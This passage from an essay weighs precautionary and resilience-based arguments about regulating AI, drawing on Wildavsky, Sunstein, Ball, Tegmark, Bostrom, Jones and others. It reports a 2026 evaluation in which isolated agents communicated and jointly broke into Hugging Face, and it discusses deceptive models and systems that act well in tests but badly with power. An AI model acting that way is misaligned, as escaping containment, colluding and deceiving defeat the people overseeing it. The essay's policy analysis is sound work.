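This is good evidence for Wildavsky's axiom of connectedness, because a measure meant to protect people seems to have killed many of them. The comparison with the accident is less useful, because shutting the reactors could not undo it. The deaths from higher prices should be compared with those from future accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, which nobody can observe. Japan also had decades of data on the costs and output of the plants it was closing, while nobody has comparable data on the harm a delay in AI would do. The study therefore supports a general warning about hidden harms, but not Andreessen's certainty about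 AI.

However, in a review for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had presented as false alarms. They found only four in which regulators had taken precautions against a danger that turned out not to be real. One was the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. Many of the other 84 cases involved real risks, or risks that scientists were still disputing.

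The 88 cases came from critics' lists, so four out of 88 is not an error rate for regulators in general. It does show that the critics chose most of their examples badly. But Hansen and Tickner counted a precaution as mistaken only if the danger was unreal. A reactor can melt down, so the Japanese shutdown would not count as a false alarm however many people died of cold. Their review counters the charge that regulators often act against imaginary dangers, but leaves open Wildavsky's charge that measures against real dangers can do more harm than good.

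### Resilience without denying the danger

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more moderate position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet more than an impending superintelligence. They still expect accidents, misuse and serious social harm, and they want governments to prepare. They recommend a strategy of resilience and reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses for developers or a ban on open models.

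They reject nonproliferation for two main reasons. It would be hard to enforce, because knowledge of how to build these models is widespread and costs keep falling. It would also make society brittle. If many applications depend on a few models, one flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if a restricted model leaks, a society that had relied on the restriction would have few other defenses. This argument resembles Wildavsky's warning in 1979 that heavy reliance on anticipation can mean fewer accidents but worse ones.

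Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" more broadly than Wildavsky did. Their version, which draws on the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, includes steps taken before any harm occurs, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protections, and stronger defenses for critical infrastructure. Some of these steps would count as anticipation in Wildavsky's terms, so their position is more cautious than the label suggests.

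Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that anyone can give well-founded probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This comes close to the Knightian uncertainty in which Sunstein and Gardiner find maximin tempting, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not adopt it. They ask for policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right, and they object to restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject.

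Most of their proposals meet that standard, but they admit that some do not. For example, promoting competition through open models would reduce the concentration of power if AI is a normal technology, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and staying ready to change course. However, a government that later decides to restrict open models cannot take back the ones already released.

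In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI's dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that precautionary rules can be warranted but need a stronger justification than other rules, because they restrict people before anyone has shown harm. They also argued that restricting access might give defenders only a few extra months, because rivals soon match the leading models.

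Kapoor and Narayanan treat voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders useful time. They concede that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at risk. Their remedy, resilience, needs money, legislation and cooperation among agencies, and they acknowledge that the US government has done little of this. This is a serious problem for their case, because it depends on resilience that the country largely has not built.

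### Ball's argument from lock-in

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, believes that superintelligence is likely within twenty years but still thinks most proposed rules are premature. In a September 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he argued that laws are hard to change once people have built institutions around them, so a rule based on an early guess can commit a society to the wrong path. For example, a law written to prevent rogue AI might suppress open models, which Ball thinks could turn out to be an important check on the power of a few huge companies. He said he might be wrong about open models and gave that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

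His other example is how AI systems will learn new skills on the job. Developers might give a system a much larger working memory, and the rules could then stay roughly as they are. Or they might build systems that continually rewrite their own internal settings, which would create quite different risks. Legislators who write detailed rules today must guess which approach developers will take.

Ball accepts anticipation where the threat is well defined. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that quantum computers could break today's encryption, and they know what kind of replacement is needed, so he supports introducing it early. He also favors stronger defenses against biological and computer attacks. According to the summary by Wiblin, who conducted the interview, Ball supports these measures as well:

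- Developers should disclose how they reduce risks and publish specifications of how their models are meant to behave.
- The law should protect whistleblowers.
- Companies that sell computing power should check who their customers are.
- Courts should hold developers liable for harms that regulators did not predict.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that rules for the most advanced AI apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Ball would identify those developers by their research spending, because he expects thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model to become outdated.

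Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. In between, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which convinced him that dangerous capabilities were closer. This is a good example of waiting for evidence and then acting on it. Ball added that California lost little by waiting, since no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is weak support, because a year without a catastrophe would be likely even if the annual risk were several percent.

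Wiblin objected that a government that waits for clarity may act too late, and that it could pass rules early and revise them as it learns. The second point uses Wildavsky's method of trial and error against Ball, since a law can also be a trial. Ball's answer depends on legislatures being bad at correcting their errors, which Thierer's figures on old regulations partly support. But inaction can also be hard to reverse, because lawmakers may no longer be able to regulate a company that becomes as powerful as Ball fears while they wait.

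### Replies to a ban on superintelligence

Proposals to ban superintelligence are much closer to the strong form than SB 1047 was. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. By September 2026, there were bills for a ban in the United States and the United Kingdom, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

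Ball, then a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, rejected the statement as counterproductive and silly. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports Ball's argument that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". In a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark on Liron Shapira's program, Ball argued that a ban would have many side effects. This argument applies the axiom of connectedness to enforcement, because the prohibition itself needs powers that can do harm. Ball has since announced on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team. The move gives him a stake in the question, though he made these arguments before it.

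### The borrowed arguments and the originals

The critiques fit some of these proposals well and others badly. The Hawaii bill and a ban on superintelligence put the burden of proof on developers. SB 1047 did not require anyone to prove a model harmless, so opponents who quoted Wildavsky against it were using an argument about prohibition to oppose a duty of care. They could still argue that the duty would cost too much or deter small developers, but they would need evidence about the bill's likely effects.

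Opponents of AI restrictions mostly leave out Sunstein's own argument. Thierer quotes *Laws of Fear* for a definition of the principle, then says that worst-case thinking paralyzes regulators and leads them to add red tape. That is nearly the reverse of Sunstein's paralysis argument, under which the strong form of the principle would forbid the red tape too. These writers usually complain that precaution leads to bad results, which is Wildavsky's claim. Citing Sunstein would also be awkward for them now, because he names AI in a 2024 essay as a case where strong protective measures may be reasonable.

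Opponents of AI restrictions mostly leave out the exceptions that Wildavsky and Sunstein made for catastrophe. AEI's post on SB 1047 and Reason's article on the Hawaii bill both omit Wildavsky's, and Andreessen's manifesto allows no exception. Thierer does make one, but other people's summaries can narrow it. *The high price of regulating AI*, which the R Street Institute carries on its website, describes his position as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". That wording would exclude a catastrophe that is neither concrete nor near, although his own list in 2022 could have covered it.

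These writers have a reasonable answer in Wildavsky's own scheme. He recommends resilience where people cannot predict a danger well and do not know the remedy, and both conditions seem to hold for much of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject most advance regulation because the risks are so hard to ascertain before deployment. Ball's exceptions also fit the scheme. He favors anticipation for encryption because the threat is predictable and the remedy is known.

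This answer works well for the many AI harms that society can survive and correct. For an irreversible harm, it works only if lesser failures give enough warning first. Narayanan and Kapoor think they will, because organizations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical ones. In their view, a system that interprets commands too literally would fail those earlier tests. This reasoning is harder to apply to a system that behaves well in the tests but badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behavior, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with the help of AI.

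## How AI safety advocates reply, and where the two sides differ

Thierer once recommended Wildavsky's books to Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and wants more progress. In their online exchange, Thierer quoted Wildavsky's warning that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to people who are less used to it. Crawford replied that he largely agreed but saw one problem. He wrote that people must avoid errors when the danger is catastrophic. When the danger is existential, meaning that it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, they cannot learn or recover from an error. He argued that worse risks therefore need more analysis and planning in advance.

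Crawford's reply adds the severity of the harm, which Wildavsky's table left out, and still allows trial and error for ordinary dangers. Many people who want to restrict AI take the same view, so they can accept most of what Wildavsky wrote about reactors and drugs while denying that it applies to the most powerful AI systems.

### Whether anyone is left to learn from the error

The argument goes back at least to *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Bostrom held that a reactive approach cannot work for dangers of this kind. One of his reasons was that humanity learned to cope with epidemics, wars, earthquakes and industrial accidents by going through them many times. None of those disasters decided the fate of the species, so people never developed the instincts or institutions to deal with one that would.

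Bostrom's first example of a man-made existential risk is the first test of an atomic bomb, because some people worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but he counts it as a risk because people did not know this at the time. Wildavsky's side can object that this definition is too broad. If any subjective chance of disaster counts, someone can allege an existential risk from almost any new technology, just as Wildavsky complained that people did with chemicals. Bostrom adds that a risk is more serious when it is fairly probable and when people can do something about it. That is sensible, but somebody has to estimate the probability.

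In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark granted that learning from mistakes worked well for cars. After people died, governments required seat belts and set speed limits. But he thinks technology eventually becomes so powerful that even one mistake is too many, as with hydrogen bombs and superintelligence. He considers self-driving cars and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to be below that level of power, so he would leave much of AI to Wildavsky's method of trial and error.

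The best answer to Bostrom and Tegmark is that a trial can be smaller than the disaster it is meant to prevent. Ball argued that speculation alone can't show whether superintelligence is safe, and that researchers have to build at least large parts of such a system and study them in a constrained setting. If dangerous tendencies show up in weaker or confined systems, people can survive those errors and learn from them, even when the same fault would be fatal at full scale.

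During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but the independent evaluator METR found that many of them had been communicating and had joined in the attack. A follower of Wildavsky can read this as an error that people caught and corrected. Outsiders investigated, OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, and California has sued the company, which is the kind of after-the-fact remedy Thierer prefers. A safety advocate can read the break-in, which OpenAI itself called a "warning shot", as a warning that a more capable system might escape in the same way and do irreparable harm.

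The incident supports half of Ball's answer, because it suggests that some serious faults do appear early, in systems that people can still stop. But his answer also depends on constrained settings holding, and this one failed.

### Acting without reliable probabilities

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued on their blog, AI Snake Oil, against acting on unreliable estimates of extinction risk. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replied that their objection to restricting freedom because of disputed beliefs would invalidate a large share of existing law. He pointed out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise odds, but conceded that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

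Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, also denied that the estimates are empty. He broke the extinction scenario into parts and looked for precedents for each:

- For AI that exceeds human abilities in general, he pointed to the games and tests on which AI already beat most people.
- For AI that pursues the wrong goals, he cited a system that was trained to sort data quickly and did so by deleting the data.
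- For the extinction of a less capable species, he cited the effect of humans on other animals, which now die out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

Multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives a probability for the whole. The precedents are good evidence that each part is possible, but they hardly narrow down how likely it is. If each of the three probabilities could reasonably be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the product could range from 0.1 to 73 percent. That range is too wide to settle a policy argument, though even its lower end would be alarming for a risk of extinction.

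In his main reply, which does not depend on the numbers, Tokson proposed maximin and concluded that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. As Gardiner recognized, maximin is reasonable only when people lose little that they care about by being cautious. Tokson's own example, SB 1047, probably met that condition, because it left developers free to build. A long ban on superintelligence probably would not, because it could delay cures for common diseases. Tokson accepted that lost benefits can make a regulation unjustified.

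Strictly applied, maximin also gives no reason to prefer SB 1047 to doing nothing, because it compares only the worst outcomes, and extinction would still have been possible with the bill in force. A measure strict enough to rule out extinction would satisfy maximin, but it would probably require giving up too much to meet Gardiner's conditions. To defend modest laws, Tokson needs the ordinary argument that a measure that imposes little burden is worth taking if it makes a terrible outcome somewhat less likely. This is a good argument, but it uses probabilities, however rough.

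Some people who worry about catastrophe prefer cost-benefit analysis to the precautionary principle. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) wanted federal agencies to look for catastrophic and existential risks and report on them every year, but he rejected the precautionary principle as a way to evaluate the remedies. He argued that officials have to choose some policy and that any choice implies a view of the odds, so they should state their estimates and weigh benefits against costs. He also wanted them to justify such policies in words, because a calculation that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss is easy to get badly wrong. Sunstein has since disputed that choosing a policy implies a view of the odds, but the proposal shows that a person can take extinction seriously without adopting either maximin or the strong form of the precautionary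 principle.

### Who has to prove what

The two sides disagree most openly about the burden of proof. Safety advocates have proposed at least three ways of putting it on developers, some stricter than others.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 is the strong form of the precautionary principle with an extra condition. It requires public support as well as scientific consensus, so a developer who proved a system safe would still have to wait for public support.

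Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. An outright ban is stricter than the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which the proponents of an activity can lift a restriction by showing that the activity is safe.

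Tegmark helped found the institute behind the statement, but in the debate he defended something closer to how the United States regulates drugs. A company would have to give independent experts quantitative evidence of a system's harms and benefits, and the experts would approve the system if the harms were small enough. This is also strong-form precaution, because a powerful system could not be released until its maker had made the case for it. But the standard of proof is lower, much like the one Sachs proposed. Tegmark said he would be happy to begin with a single light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case before launch that its system will not overthrow the government.

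Ball answered that regulators do not usually ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials, he said, check that a plane's parts meet standards developed through long experience, such as those for the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than demand proof that the plane will never crash. He said nobody has comparable standards for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that the government need only set the goal and let companies work out how to reach it. For example, he said, the builder of a nuclear reactor must show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

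The reactor example helps Tegmark less than it seems to. Engineers can attempt that calculation because they know a good deal about how reactors fail. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe, no company could pass such a test, and the approval system would work as a ban. Tegmark would accept that result for superintelligence, since he thinks companies should come back when they can make the case. But whether a law works as an approval system or a ban then depends as much on the state of the science as on the law's wording.

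Ball's political objection is harder to answer. He expects that a regulator with power over such a general technology would soon use it for other purposes. He would not worry much if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he thinks a panel that included unions and other interested groups might block a useful model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and his single light requirement is partly a response to it, though legislators might not keep the requirement that narrow.

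Ball also thought that a company would not release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known about the harm. He greatly overstated the number of American victims. The US drug regulator had refused to approve thalidomide, which spared most American families, so the actual history supports his argument better than his version did.

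Ball conceded that lawsuits deal badly with extreme risks, because the damages could exceed everything a company owns, and that they are useless if everyone is dead. For pandemics, he prefers controls later in the chain, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen the orders for dangerous sequences. That works where an attacker needs a physical product that someone can check. The equivalent for a system that escapes its developer's control is less clear, and here Ball relies mainly on his belief that such an escape is very unlikely.

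### Weighing the two dangers

Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if companies are allowed to release superintelligence without approval. Shapira concluded that the policies they favor follow from these numbers. That is mostly right, although Ball's doubts about regulators would still apply if his estimate were higher.

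In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) models how much the decision to run advanced AI depends on the numbers. In one example, each year of running it raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society decides how many years to run it, and if humanity survives, it keeps the higher standard of living permanently. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. At first the gamble is worth taking, because a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six years of consumption is an expected loss of 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain.

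As people get richer, however, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. With a common assumption about risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), the value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1 years of consumption, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. At today's level *c* is 1, which gives the original value of six. Society should stop when the cost of another year equals the gain:

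7*c* − 1 = 10, so *c* ≈ 1.57

At this rate, consumption takes about four and a half years to grow by 57 percent, and the risk of extinction over that time adds up to about 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss in even the first year is 12 percent, which exceeds the 10 percent gain, so society should not run the AI at all.

Jones calls these annual risks "completely made up", and the model's answer is also very sensitive to risk aversion. If the coefficient of risk aversion is 1 instead of 2, the best choice in the model is to run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for consumption 55 times as high. The model is therefore more useful for showing which disagreements change the answer, and it can't be used to estimate the risk itself.

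One of these is whether AI would help people live longer. In a second version of the model, society faces a single gamble instead of an annual one. With a coefficient of 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of extinction of up to about 5 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the limit rises to 29 percent, because longer lives lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. Ball's estimate of the risk is far below both limits, and Tegmark's is far above them. Tokson reported that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, the choice would depend on the medical benefits. Jones notes that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse than that, and they should set the limits lower.

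Bostrom has since given the medical benefits much more weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 years if superintelligence succeeds and keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

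This is the most serious challenge to the safety advocates' use of maximin, since everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds superintelligence and medicine does not otherwise defeat aging. But the 97 percent figure compares launching at once with never launching, so it doesn't count against a delay. When Bostrom assumes that safety research can reduce the risk over time, he finds that waiting is often best, usually for a few years at most. In many cases he favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. This approach relies on trial and error before release, so it again requires that researchers can confine the system.

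Bostrom counts only people who already exist. Someone who also counts future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those lives, while a delay would usually only postpone the benefits. He left that perspective for later work and wrote that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. He also listed ways a pause could backfire, such as development moving to less careful countries or into secret military programs, or enforcement creating a powerful system of control.

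The economist Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, set out a general method for weighing both kinds of regulatory error, banning something harmless and permitting something harmful. How strong the evidence of harm must be to justify a restriction depends on the prior odds and on the loss from each error. Suppose the odds are ten to one that a product is harmless, but permitting a harmful one would cause a hundred times as much loss as banning a harmless one. A regulator should then restrict the product unless the evidence favors harmlessness by more than ten to one. When the expected losses from the two errors are closer, the best policy is to wait and monitor, for instance by allowing small, supervised trials.

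Kaivanto's method counts the harms that a precaution itself causes, as Wildavsky and Sunstein both demanded, and it can still justify a precaution without proof of danger. It also helps to explain why the AI debate is so polarized. If people doubt that the evidence can distinguish harmful systems from harmless ones, they lose any option between a ban and free development, and each group chooses according to which error it expects to be worse. Kaivanto concludes that regulators cannot apply the method to general-purpose AI models, because these have too many possible uses for anyone to list the consequences of a mistake. Regulators could still use it for particular applications, such as a medical device.

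### Safeguards without central control

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took a position between the two sides in 2025. She accepted much of the case against central control, agreeing that keeping powerful AI in a few hands gets harder as costs fall, and that the surveillance and concentration of power it requires are also dangerous. She still wanted safeguards. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in a few expensive models and spread later, and she proposed using that interval, which she called an adaptation buffer, to prepare defenses.

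Her proposal uses the first appearance of a danger as a warning for everyone else. This is close to what Wildavsky meant by resilience, but her proposal also requires people to look for the danger early and act before it has done much harm. How much it helps against misuse depends on how long the interval lasts, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect only a few months. It offers less protection against a system that its own developer cannot control, because that failure could occur in the first model, before anyone has had time to prepare.
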